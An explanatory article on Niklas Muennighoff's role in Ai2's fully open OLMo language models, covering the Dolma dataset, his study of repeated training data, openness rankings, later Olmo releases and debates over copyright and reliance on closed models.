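# Niklas Muennighoff and the fully open language models OLMo and OLMo 2

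## Muennighoff, Ai2 and the meaning of a fully open model

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Most companies that build strong language models keep their training data and methods private, but Ai2 published both the first OLMo, in February 2024, and OLMo 2, that November, with their data, code, training logs and copies of the model saved during training.

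Niklas Muennighoff, a machine-learning researcher from Munich, co-wrote the first OLMo paper, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), which has 43 authors. He did not co-write the OLMo 2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), but its acknowledgements include him among the Ai2 colleagues who shared findings from related projects. Between the two releases he led OLMoE, a separate Ai2 model. The OLMo 2 team reused OLMoE's training data, which is his main link to OLMo 2.

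### Work before OLMo

Muennighoff's bachelor's degree, from Peking University, is in business administration, not computer science, according to *Niklas Muennighoff*, a profile by Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship programme at Stanford. He is now working on a PhD at Stanford. While in Beijing, he built a system for reducing hate speech that placed second among 3,300 teams in a competition sponsored by Meta. He also led the creation of MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare the meaning of texts.

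Much of his early work on language models took place in large open collaborations. One of them, BigScience, produced BLOOM in 2022, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The BLOOM paper has hundreds of authors, and *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the paper on OLMo's training data, cites it with the full list. The list includes Muennighoff, Iz Beltagy and Jesse Dodge, as well as Kyle Lo and Nishant Subramani, who also became OLMo authors. *Dolma* names Beltagy and Dodge as two of OLMo's three project leads. Such a long list is weak evidence that any two people on it worked together, but Beltagy and Muennighoff also both worked on an 18-author paper from 2022 about which language model to train with a budget of a million GPU hours. Muennighoff was also first author of *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*,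 which is listed on the ACL Anthology page of his co-author Sheng Shen.

BigCode, a sister collaboration, built models of program code. Muennighoff is a co-author of its StarCoder model (2023) and the first author of OctoPack, a 2023 paper on training code models to follow instructions. His publication list on the bibliography site dblp, *Niklas Muennighoff*, also includes StarCoder 2, from February 2024. The list has nine preprints from that month, including OLMo and Dolma, so OLMo was one of many projects he worked on.

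His name is also among the more than twenty on the author list of the EleutherAI evaluation harness, a software package that runs the same tests on different language models so that their scores are comparable. The list does not show what each person contributed. Groeneveld and colleagues used the harness as a template for the tests they ran during OLMo's training.

Muennighoff's work most directly relevant to OLMo is a study of repeated training data, which he did at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Most developers of large models had trained for a single epoch, one full pass over the data, and some researchers advised against reusing any text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when developers run out of new text. They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters,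 some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they held the amount of computation fixed and varied only how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens (words or parts of words) ended with an error only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. The benefit of more repetition fell sharply after about 16 epochs.

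The team also tested other remedies for a shortage of text. Mixing Python code into the training data could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests with no code in them. Filtering helped mainly when the data was noisy. The team fitted a formula to the results and published the models and datasets from its runs. The study appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, according to the CV of co-author Colin Raffel. When some OLMo models began a second epoch a few months later, the OLMo team cited the study as its reason to expect no harm from repeating the data.

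### His standing at Ai2

Muennighoff was contributing to Ai2's work by February 2024. In the Dolma paper, Soldaini and colleagues reserve authorship for people who "owned and delivered a critical piece of the puzzle", and they credit him with leading an analysis of how different filters for web text correlate. It is less clear who employed him at that point. The OLMo paper lists its authors' institutions as Ai2, the University of Washington, Yale, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. It does not list Hugging Face, his affiliation in 2023, or Contextual AI, a company that he named as an affiliation later that year.

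*Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, the OLMoE paper (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), listed Muennighoff's affiliations as Contextual AI and Ai2 in September 2024. According to his Stanford profile, he led 23 researchers at Ai2 on that project, and his Hugging Face page, *Niklas Muennighoff*, lists Ai2 among his organisations. The Stanford profile doesn't give his job title or dates at Ai2. The two affiliations are equally consistent with a joint appointment and with his leading the project while employed by Contextual AI.

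### How a language model comes about

To understand what makes a language model open, readers need to know what goes into building one. Developers start with text and discard most of it. For the Dolma dataset, Soldaini and colleagues started with about 200 terabytes of raw data, mostly web pages, and kept 11. They removed pages in languages other than English, menus and other boilerplate, toxic passages, personal information and duplicates.

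The choice of what to filter out affects the finished model. To compare filters, the Dolma team trained small models of 1.2 billion parameters on differently filtered data, stopping each run at 150 billion tokens. A single rule, which drops any paragraph that does not end in punctuation, did better than either of two complete sets of rules from earlier projects. The best result came from combining that rule with one of those sets, a recipe nobody could work out from the finished model.

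Pretraining comes next and is the longest and most expensive stage. The model reads the text in batches and predicts each next token. The training code measures how wrong the predictions were and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each correction is called a step. For OLMo, a step covered about four million tokens, and the main 7-billion-parameter model was trained for more than half a million steps. The learning rate sets the size of the corrections, and developers lower it as training goes on. Some developers, including the OLMo 2 team, add mid-training, a short second stage on higher-quality text while the learning rate falls to zero. Developers also save checkpoints during a run, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment.

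Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but has not been trained to answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The OLMo team did this in two rounds, first with examples of instructions and good responses, then with pairs of responses in which one was better than the other.

On a multiple-choice test, evaluation software usually compares the probabilities a base model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. Longer options contain more tokens and tend to get lower probabilities, so evaluators often adjust for length. Groeneveld and colleagues chose the adjustment separately for each test. Because these choices vary, two teams can report different scores for the same model on the same questions, and readers can find out why only from the evaluation code.

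### What weights alone do not allow

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, study its internals and train it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data and the code for training and evaluation, and usually with logs and intermediate checkpoints. This distinction is informal, and several organisations have since drawn up formal definitions of open-source AI.

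A researcher who has the training data can count how often a subject occurs in it, or check whether a response copies text from it. If she also has the training code, she can repeat a run with one thing changed. Checkpoints show when an ability or habit appears. OLMoE, for instance, contains many small sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the router's choices settle early in pretraining, which they could not have learned from the final weights. Logs record how the error changed during a run and can save other teams from repeating costly experiments, although the OLMo paper acknowledges that it does not document the runs that diverged or failed to learn.

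Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model learned which river flows through a certain town. With the weights alone, she can check whether the model answers correctly. OLMo also has checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, or roughly four billion tokens, so she can test them in order and find the first that gives the right answer a high probability. Ai2's tools reconstruct which text the model saw at each step. She can then search the text it saw since the previous checkpoint, and everything before that, for passages that mention both the river and the town.

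The search gives her candidate passages and a count of how often the fact had appeared in the training data. It does not prove that the model learned the fact from any one passage, because the model may have inferred the answer from related text much earlier in training. She could test whether the passages mattered by going back to an earlier checkpoint, deleting them from the data and repeating that stretch of training. This would take a lot of computing power, but she would not need Ai2's permission.

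Undisclosed training data has also made real comparisons harder to interpret. Groeneveld and colleagues gave OLMo 7B the same post-training data that an earlier Ai2 project, TÜLU 2, had used on Meta's Llama 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, OLMo scored 47.3% after the first round of post-training and TÜLU 2 scored 50.4%. Meta had reported that some MMLU test material was in Llama 2's pretraining data, which may explain part of the gap. The post-training data may also explain some of it, since its makers had Llama models in mind. Outsiders cannot separate the two effects because they do not have Llama 2's pretraining data and so cannot remove the test questions from it.

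The OLMo team could address the problem in their own model, at least for one benchmark, Paloma, which measures how well a model predicts text from 585 different domains. They removed every pretraining document that contained a paragraph from Paloma's test data. Anyone can search the pretraining data to check how thoroughly they did this.

### Open models before OLMo

By early 2024 many companies and research groups were calling their models open, but they meant different things by it. The OLMo paper sorts the main models by how much their makers released. The OLMo team had its own release to distinguish from these, but it credits its predecessors in the paper.

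| Model | What its makers released |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Weights and a brief report |
| Llama | Weights and detailed instructions for post-training |
| MPT | Weights and many details, including the make-up of the dataset, but not the data |
| Falcon | Weights and part of the pretraining data |
| Pythia, BLOOM | Weights, training code, checkpoints and data |
| LLM360 | A release with goals similar to OLMo's |

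Meta had been disclosing less about the training data for its Llama models. For the first LLaMA, in February 2023, it named the sources and their shares: 67% from the web archive Common Crawl, 15% from a cleaned web corpus, and smaller portions from code, books, Wikipedia and scientific papers. For Llama 2, five months later, Soldaini and colleagues could learn little beyond the total of two trillion tokens and Meta's assurance that the data included none from its users. Developers of closed models disclosed even less, and Soldaini and colleagues wrote that they knew "next to nothing" about the pretraining data for Anthropic's Claude.

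OLMo was therefore not the first fully open language model, and Groeneveld and colleagues do not present it as the first. They credit Pythia and BLOOM as the most open of the earlier releases and acknowledge that LLM360 had a similar goal. They claim that OLMo narrows the gap in ability between such models and models like Llama 2. In their own evaluation, Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0% on eight tests of common sense and basic science, against 70.5% for the Llama 2 model of about the same size. Falcon and MPT, whose makers had held back some or all of the data, came within a point of Llama 2.

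A shortage of open text probably explains much of the difference. EleutherAI had trained Pythia on the Pile, a public collection that Soldaini and colleagues put at 387 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 2. BLOOM's dataset was about as large, but only 30% of it was English. Larger public collections existed by then. The biggest, RedPajama v2, had 30 trillion tokens, all of them from web pages, and its makers had left most of the filtering to whoever trained on it.

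## The first OLMo release in 2024 and Muennighoff's part in it

Ai2 released the first OLMo models in February 2024, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The first version of the paper *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes one 1B model and four variants of the 7B model, which differ in architecture, training hardware or optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). The team trained all five models on at least two trillion tokens.

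### What Ai2 released

Along with the final weights, Ai2 published more than 500 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart. It also published the training code, the Dolma dataset, the software for building and searching Dolma, and the evaluation code. Together these files are enough to reconstruct the exact order of the training data. The training logs and the instruction-tuned models were not ready in February, and the team promised them for a second release.

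Ai2 released the code and weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. It also expressly allowed people to train new models on OLMo's outputs, which some other developers prohibited for their own models. Groeneveld and colleagues considered the risk of misuse low because people had mostly used base models for research, not as products. They also pointed out that comparable models were already available on permissive terms, so a stricter licence for OLMo would not remove the overall risk. The first argument fits the base models better than the chat versions the team later built.

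In the February paper, the team also wrote that a much larger model, with 65 billion parameters and 80 layers, was still training and would be out soon. They dropped it from the later version of the paper without giving a reason.

### Dolma

OLMo's training text came from Dolma, which Soldaini and colleagues assembled from six sources.

| Source | Type of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
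|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| GitHub | Program code | 210 | 411 |
| Reddit | Social media posts | 377 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | Scientific papers | 38.8 | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg | Books | 0.056 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopaedias and textbooks | 6.2 | 4.3 |

These counts total about 3.06 trillion tokens when Llama's tokenizer splits the text. The OLMo team used a different tokenizer and counted about 2.67 trillion in the same data.

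The Dolma team wanted to share the data itself as well as a description of it, which limited what they could include. They left out Books3, a book collection that Meta had used for LLaMA, because it was at the centre of copyright lawsuits. They removed any web page that contained more than five email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, and replaced those on the remaining pages with placeholders. They released the dataset under ODC-By, a licence that requires users to credit the source.

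The tools make it practical to rebuild the dataset with different rules. Soldaini and colleagues estimated that filtering all 200 terabytes of raw text would take five days on one cloud machine with 192 virtual processors. They also tested choices that other developers rarely document. For example, they compared joining the posts in a Reddit discussion into one document with keeping each post separate, and small models trained on the separate posts did better.

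### How the team trained the models

OLMo is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and its 7B version has 32 layers. The team generally chose settings that let their hardware process text quickly while trying to avoid sudden jumps in the model's error. Two of their choices simplified the usual design.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by learned numbers and often adds a learned constant, called a bias. The OLMo team left out all biases to make training more stable, as the developers of LLaMA and Google's PaLM had done. They also simplified layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network within a steady range. Many models multiply the normalised values by another set of learned numbers, but OLMo does not. Groeneveld and colleagues wrote that they believed this "non-parametric" version was the safest option and that it was the fastest of those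 they considered.

The learning rate rose over the first 5,000 steps and then fell steadily towards a tenth of its peak. The team then trained the 7B model for another 1,000 steps while lowering the rate to zero. This final stage improved the model's scores on seven of nine tests.

The team trained the 7B model twice, on separate clusters, to check that their code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia chips. One cluster was LUMI, a supercomputer run by the Finnish centre CSC, where they used up to 1,024 AMD processors. The other had 216 Nvidia A100 chips and belonged to MosaicML, by then part of Databricks. The batch sizes differed slightly, but after two trillion tokens the two models performed almost identically.

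The processors used about 135 megawatt-hours of electricity on LUMI and 104 on the MosaicML cluster. The team estimated that the MosaicML run, which took place in Australia, emitted about 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and counted no emissions for LUMI because it runs on hydroelectric power. These figures exclude debugging and trial runs.

### Testing during and after training

Every 1,000 steps, the training software tested the model on a set of multiple-choice questions. The team used the results to choose between architectures, learning-rate schedules and mixtures of data. They used many of the same tests to evaluate the finished model, so the final scores partly measure skills that the team had monitored during development.

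On the eight final tests in the later version of the paper, OLMo 7B averaged 69.3%, behind Llama 2 7B at 70.5% and ahead of Pythia 6.9B at 63.0%. The models answered without seeing any worked examples.

In the February version, OLMo led Llama 2 by an average of 71.6% to 68.4% across nine tests, but the corrected comparison puts it slightly behind. The team later removed COPA, a test of cause and effect, but this does not explain the change, because Llama 2's average on the other eight tests also rose by 4.5 points, from about 66%, while OLMo's and Pythia's stayed the same. Six additional tests show a similar pattern, with new scores only for Meta's two Llama models. The team had probably run those models again with different settings.

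Groeneveld and colleagues also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. They used Paloma, a benchmark whose test passages they had removed from OLMo's training data. Other developers had not done this, so their models may have seen some of the test text and scored better as a result. OLMo was competitive across 11 of Paloma's sources combined. It did best on ordinary web text, beating all six comparison models on C4, a cleaned web collection. It learned to predict Wikipedia and scientific papers less efficiently, which the team linked to OLMo's training data, about 89% of which came from the web.

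The base model scored only 28.3% on the MMLU exam, where random guessing among four options gives 25%. The first round of post-training raised the score to 47.3%. Post-training used very little data compared with the two trillion tokens of pretraining, so the model probably already had much of the knowledge and mainly learned how to use it to answer questions.

The second round, on pairs of better and worse responses, had mixed effects. The MMLU score fell slightly to 46.1%, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 15.5% to 11.0%. But on a test designed to provoke hateful text, the share of toxic responses fell from 14.4% to 1.7%. It had been 81.4% for the base model.

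### Muennighoff's credited contributions

The February paper ends with a list of who worked on what. Muennighoff is one of 13 people listed under "model training and architecture", but he is not listed under data, evaluation, post-training or licensing. The names are in alphabetical order, with no description of what each person did, so readers cannot tell whether he wrote code, ran experiments or advised on design. The paper therefore gives no basis for crediting him with any particular feature of the model. The history of OLMo's public code repository can show who submitted a piece of code, but not who suggested an idea or interpreted a result.

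The Dolma credits are more specific. They list Muennighoff as the leader of the analysis of web filters, with support from Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini. He and Lo also supported Ben Bogin, who led experiments on how different amounts of program code in the training data affected 1B models.

Muennighoff measured how far filters for quality, toxicity and duplication agree, which bears on a compromise in Dolma. The team had tried two settings for removing toxic web text. The strict one removed about 29–35% of the text and generally produced better models, while the lenient one removed only 5.5–7.3%. They chose the lenient setting because the three kinds of filter removed mostly different texts, so the combined losses under strict filtering would have left too little data. Soldaini and colleagues list Muennighoff's analysis among the work done after the dataset was finished, so it may have explained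 the compromise without having led to it.

The experiments on code were close to his earlier research. In the 2023 study of repeated data, Muennighoff and colleagues had also mixed Python code into the training text, and scores on two language tasks jumped as soon as they added any. One task was writing sentences from structured data, and the other was answering questions about simple stories. The team suggested that code had taught the models to keep track of things over long passages.

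Muennighoff's team had also used LUMI before OLMo, for the 2023 study, with help from staff at LUMI and AMD. Their largest models had 8.7 billion parameters, more than OLMo 7B. That experience would have been useful to the OLMo team, but the paper's credits do not list any work by him on OLMo's LUMI runs.

### The study behind the second epoch

The OLMo team relied on the 2023 study when they started a second epoch. They had trained the 7B model on a sample of two trillion tokens from Dolma. After one pass, they reshuffled the sample and continued training on it, stopping at 2.46 trillion tokens. Groeneveld and colleagues wrote that the effect of repeating this much text "should be negligible". The team still had unused text, about 0.67 trillion tokens of Dolma outside the sample.

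The study's central question was how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their models on parts of C4. They gave the runs with less data a subset of the text used in the runs with more, so that differences would come from repetition and not from the choice of text. They reshuffled the data after each epoch and measured the error on text kept out of training.

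Besides the experiments with a fixed amount of computation, they ran others that fixed the amount of unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the size of the model and the number of epochs. They then looked for a formula that fitted the results.

They started with a formula that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

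L is the model's error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. The formula treats every token as new. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with a smaller number, the effective amount of data. They assumed that each time a model rereads a text, it gains a fixed fraction less than it did the time before. Adding up the value of every reading and simplifying the sum gives:

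D′ = U + U × c × (1 − e^(−R/c))

Here D′ is the effective data, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. The constant c determines how quickly repetition loses its value. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave c = 15.39, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. They treated surplus parameters similarly, since a model too large for its dataset also gains less from each added parameter. The new formula explained 78% of the variation in the results, compared with 14% for the Chinchilla formula.

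The table shows what the formula gives for different numbers of epochs, with one full pass over the dataset as the unit.

| Epochs | Data processed | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.23 (OLMo 7B) | 1.23 | 1.228 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.73 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 |

For OLMo 7B, U is 2 trillion tokens. The model read another 0.46 trillion, so R is 0.46 ÷ 2, or 0.23. The steps are:

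- R/c = 0.23 ÷ 15.39 = 0.01495
- 1 − e^(−0.01495) = 0.01484
- 2 trillion × 15.39 × 0.01484 = about 0.457 trillion

The 0.46 trillion repeated tokens were therefore equivalent to about 0.457 trillion new ones, or 99.3% as many. The difference is about 3.4 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo was trained on between two checkpoints. The full formula for the error predicts that the extra training lowered it by about 0.005, from roughly 2.1. New text would have lowered it by only another 0.00003.

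These numbers come from applying the formula well outside the range of the experiments. Muennighoff's team trained on at most 900 billion tokens in a single run, used only web text for the main fit and worked with an older model design. Under the formula, more repetition can never make a model worse, but in some of their runs, such as those with 44 epochs, the error began to rise partway through training. Neither problem seriously weakens the OLMo team's conclusion, because the OLMo team repeated less than a quarter of its data, once, and Muennighoff's team had found little harm from repeating a whole dataset three times.

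The result does not apply to every kind of repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier study by Danny Hernandez and others, which found that repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Duplicate web pages can have this effect, because a model may see a few passages many times within a single epoch. The Dolma team removed duplicates for efficiency, discarding more than half of their web documents because the addresses were repeated. OLMo's second epoch, by contrast, repeated a random part of the dataset once.

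When text is scarce and computing power is fixed, the study's formula favours more epochs over more parameters. To check this, the team trained two models on 25 billion unique tokens with the same amount of computation. One had the size given by the Chinchilla formula, and the other had 27% fewer parameters and trained for longer. The smaller model ended with the lower error.

Other researchers have since used the formula for questions unrelated to OLMo. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses it to compare ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a text. Researchers are still studying the value of repetition, as in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a paper on training for multiple epochs.

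## How OLMo became a standard for openness, and the objections to it

The first OLMo paper, which Muennighoff co-wrote with Groeneveld and others, won the Best Theme Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences on language technology. The theme that year was open science, open data and open models. Muennighoff also co-wrote the Dolma paper, which won a Best Resource Paper Award at the same conference.

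OLMo has since become a common example of a fully open model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "completely open-source". When Ai2 released Olmo 3 (now capitalised this way) in November 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025) that the series stood out from most open-weight models because Ai2 included the training data and checkpoints.

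### The 2024 definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the model's weights and the code for training and running it, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can get any part that is public or for sale.

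The definition does not require developers to release the data itself. The OSI wanted the definition to cover models trained on text that developers cannot legally share, such as medical records. Critics objected that a description of the data is not enough to repeat a training run or check what text a model was trained on.

The OSI tested the definition on existing models. OLMo passed, as did Pythia, Google's T5 and two models from LLM360, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. OLMo also meets the critics' stricter demand, because Ai2 released the text of its pretraining data.

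Nathan Lambert, an OLMo author, had expected some developers to resist being classified. In *The koan of an open-source LLM*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he discussed a scheme that puts Llama, Mistral and Gemma in a middle tier of models with public weights, and predicted that the leaders of the open-model movement would be unhappy to lose their place at the top.

### OLMo in the rankings

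Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched an openness index in December 2025. It awards points for access to a model's weights, pretraining data, post-training data and methods, and for the licences on them. OLMo came first with 89, though no model got full marks. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which Artificial Analysis also called highly open, scored 67.

The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project with Dutch research funding, covers many more models and rates them on 12 criteria. In August 2025 its staff called OLMo "the current leading openness champion". A year later OLMo was fourth on the list, behind YuLan from Renmin University of China, the Swiss model Apertus, and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that Muennighoff helped create. The list seems to run from most to least open, since the last entry is Lumo, which the staff had called the least open assistant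 they had added.

OLMo's fall was not caused by Ai2 starting to withhold material. The index's entry for Olmo 3 records public data, weights and code for every stage. The only point it leaves unsettled is whether a peer-reviewed paper on the new model will follow. Neither ranking tests whether an outsider could rebuild a model from the published files.

Some organisations also use openness to choose software. Nextcloud, whose collaboration platform is used by Germany's federal government, gave Olmo 3 its highest rating for ethical AI, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026).

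### Studies that needed OLMo's data or checkpoints

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model worse after post-training, although developers usually assume it helps. They gave OLMo 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining the same instruction training. The one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens ended up more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They concluded that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to later changes, so post-training damages more of what the model has learned.

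The learning rate had also fallen between the OLMo checkpoints, so comparing them was an imperfect experiment. The team therefore trained its own small models under controlled conditions and found the same effect. The OLMo checkpoints showed that the effect could also occur in a much larger model, which would have been expensive to train for one study.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how long models remember test questions that leak into their training data. They inserted benchmark questions, some of them 144 times, into the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Small amounts of leakage inflated the scores of models trained on the amount of data that the Chinchilla formula recommends. Models trained on more than five times that amount could forget even the questions they had seen 144 times.

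The team then continued pretraining OLMo 7B with leaked questions added, and the results agreed with the earlier ones. Ai2 had trained OLMo 7B on about 17 times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter usually derived from Chinchilla. A question leaked early in such a long run may therefore have little effect on the final score, though a leak near the end could still matter.

Leaked questions can also distort research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Some models improve even when the rewards are random, which suggests that training is bringing out memorised answers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) removed overlaps between their model's training data and the benchmarks, then trained it with random rewards, and its scores stayed flat or fell. This doesn't prove that no question leaked, but outsiders can search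 the training data to check, which they can't do for the Qwen models from Alibaba that many reinforcement-learning studies use.

Researchers also use the checkpoints to study how models learn language. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, covers Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Ai2 has pointed to other work that uses its releases to study unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text.

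### Olmo 3 and the model flow

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. The announcement, *Olmo 3*, uses the term "model flow" for all the stages, checkpoints, datasets and dependencies that go into a model. The idea is that someone who wants a chemistry model, for example, can add chemistry text during pretraining or mid-training instead of only adjusting the finished model.

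The 32B model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of mid-training and another 100 billion of long documents, which extended the length of text the model can handle to about 65,000 tokens. Ai2 published the exact data for each stage and the larger collections from which the team selected it, including 9 trillion tokens for pretraining. It also published samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for researchers with less computing power.

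The main new model, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ai2 extended the model's reinforcement learning by 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, released in December 2025. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, Olmo 3.1 Think scores 80.6%, compared with 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that Ai2 had released in March 2025.

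Muennighoff did not co-author the Olmo 3 paper. The team repeated higher-quality documents during pretraining, a practice related to his 2023 study, but this is not evidence that he worked on the model.

Ai2's later models are more experimental. Ai2 presented Olmo Hybrid at the COLM conference in October 2026. The model replaces most of the usual attention layers, which look back at all the earlier text, with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size. This saves memory on long texts. Bolmo reads bytes instead of tokens, and *Nature* published a paper on the technique behind it the same month. Ai2 also released Olmo-core 3 that month, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which, like Muennighoff's OLMoE, use only some of their sub-networks for each token.

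The newest release is Olmicro (30 November 2026), a set of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 designed it as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model does no better than chance on MMLU. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists 1,707 checkpoints across the five models. The team fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Researchers can therefore try an idea on the small models with some confidence that the result will carry over to larger ones, at least within this range of sizes.

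### Rival projects and the gap to open-weight models

Several other groups now build fully open models. Marin, led from Stanford, runs its experiments in public, including the ones that fail. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, covers more than 1,800 languages. Hugging Face makes the small SmolLM models, and LLM360 makes K2-V2. Ettinger and colleagues tested several of these base models with their own benchmark suite. Qwen 2.5 is the only model in their table whose training data is private.

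| Base model | Maths | Code | Science and medicine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin 32B | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |

The Olmo 3 team call their base models the strongest fully open collection. This claim holds for maths and code among models of its size, but K2-V2, which has more than twice as many parameters, is well ahead in maths. K2-V2's scores come from a version that LLM360 uploaded in January 2026, after Olmo 3 came out. Among much smaller models, Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 on the same benchmark suite and SmolLM3 3B averages 56.7, although SmolLM3 was trained on more than twice as many tokens as Olmicro.

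Ai2's models now perform nearly as well as open-weight models of similar size. Olmo 3.1 Think beats Qwen 3 32B on 7 of the 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues report. It scores 78.1% to Qwen's 70.9% on the 2025 AIME and is far ahead on one instruction-following test. It trails by almost 10 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by about 7 on a coding test. The Olmo team chose the tests, so these differences are a guide rather than an independent ranking.

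Olmo 3.1 partly meets the standard the team set in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, where they wrote that fully open models must be competitive, not just "replications of models that came out 6 to 12 months ago". Qwen 3 came out in April 2025, about eight months before Olmo 3.1.

Olmo 3 is much further behind the best open-weight models of any size. Developers now release weights for models many times its size, such as Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from Chinese companies, as the top two open-weight models. Ai2's latest models are smaller than Olmo 3, so Ai2 has probably fallen further behind.

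### Copyrighted and personal text

Nobody asked most of the people who wrote Dolma's web pages for permission. Other developers use similar text, but Ai2 also redistributes it, which could be a separate infringement. The dataset's ODC-By licence does not solve this, because it covers rights in the collection, not the copyright in each page. Dolma's filters for email addresses and similar details would also miss a private story about a named person.

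In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, Anastasia Stasenko (2026) argues that no AI model, including OLMo, is open source in the way software is. She runs Pleias, a French company that trains models on public-domain and openly licensed text, so she has a commercial interest in a stricter standard. Her objection is still serious, because a developer can license all of a program's code, while Ai2 doesn't own most of the text it publishes.

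In Ai2's defence, publishing OLMo's data lets a writer search it for her own work and ask for its removal, which she cannot do with a private dataset. But by then, other people may have copied the data, and Ai2 has already trained the model on it.

The Apertus team tried to deal with the problem earlier. They removed text from websites whose owners have opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the owners opted out. They also used a training method that makes it harder for the model to memorise passages word for word. Apertus scores lower than Olmo 3, but the gap does not measure how much these precautions lowered performance, because about 40% of Apertus's pretraining data is in languages other than English and its training differed in other ways.

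### Training data from closed models

Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the post-training of OLMo 2 to write some of the example problems and to judge which of several responses was best. Researchers can read the resulting data, but they cannot see why GPT-4o rated one response above another or trace the text it generated to the documents it was trained on. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models.

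Ai2 can reply that it published GPT-4o's outputs. If OpenAI withdraws the model, anyone can still repeat the training on exactly the same examples, but they cannot generate a new version of the data in the same way.

Experiments for Olmo 3 show how much the team still depended on a closed model to judge responses. In one method, the team built preference pairs without a judge by treating a large Qwen 3 model's response as the better one and a very small Qwen 3 model's response as the worse one. A development model trained on these pairs averaged 57.6 across nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 when trained on OLMo 2's preference data. Adding pairs judged by a newer GPT model raised the average to 60.4. Without GPT, the team would therefore have lost about three points here, but it would still have relied on Qwen, whose training data is also private.

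### The cost of repeating a run

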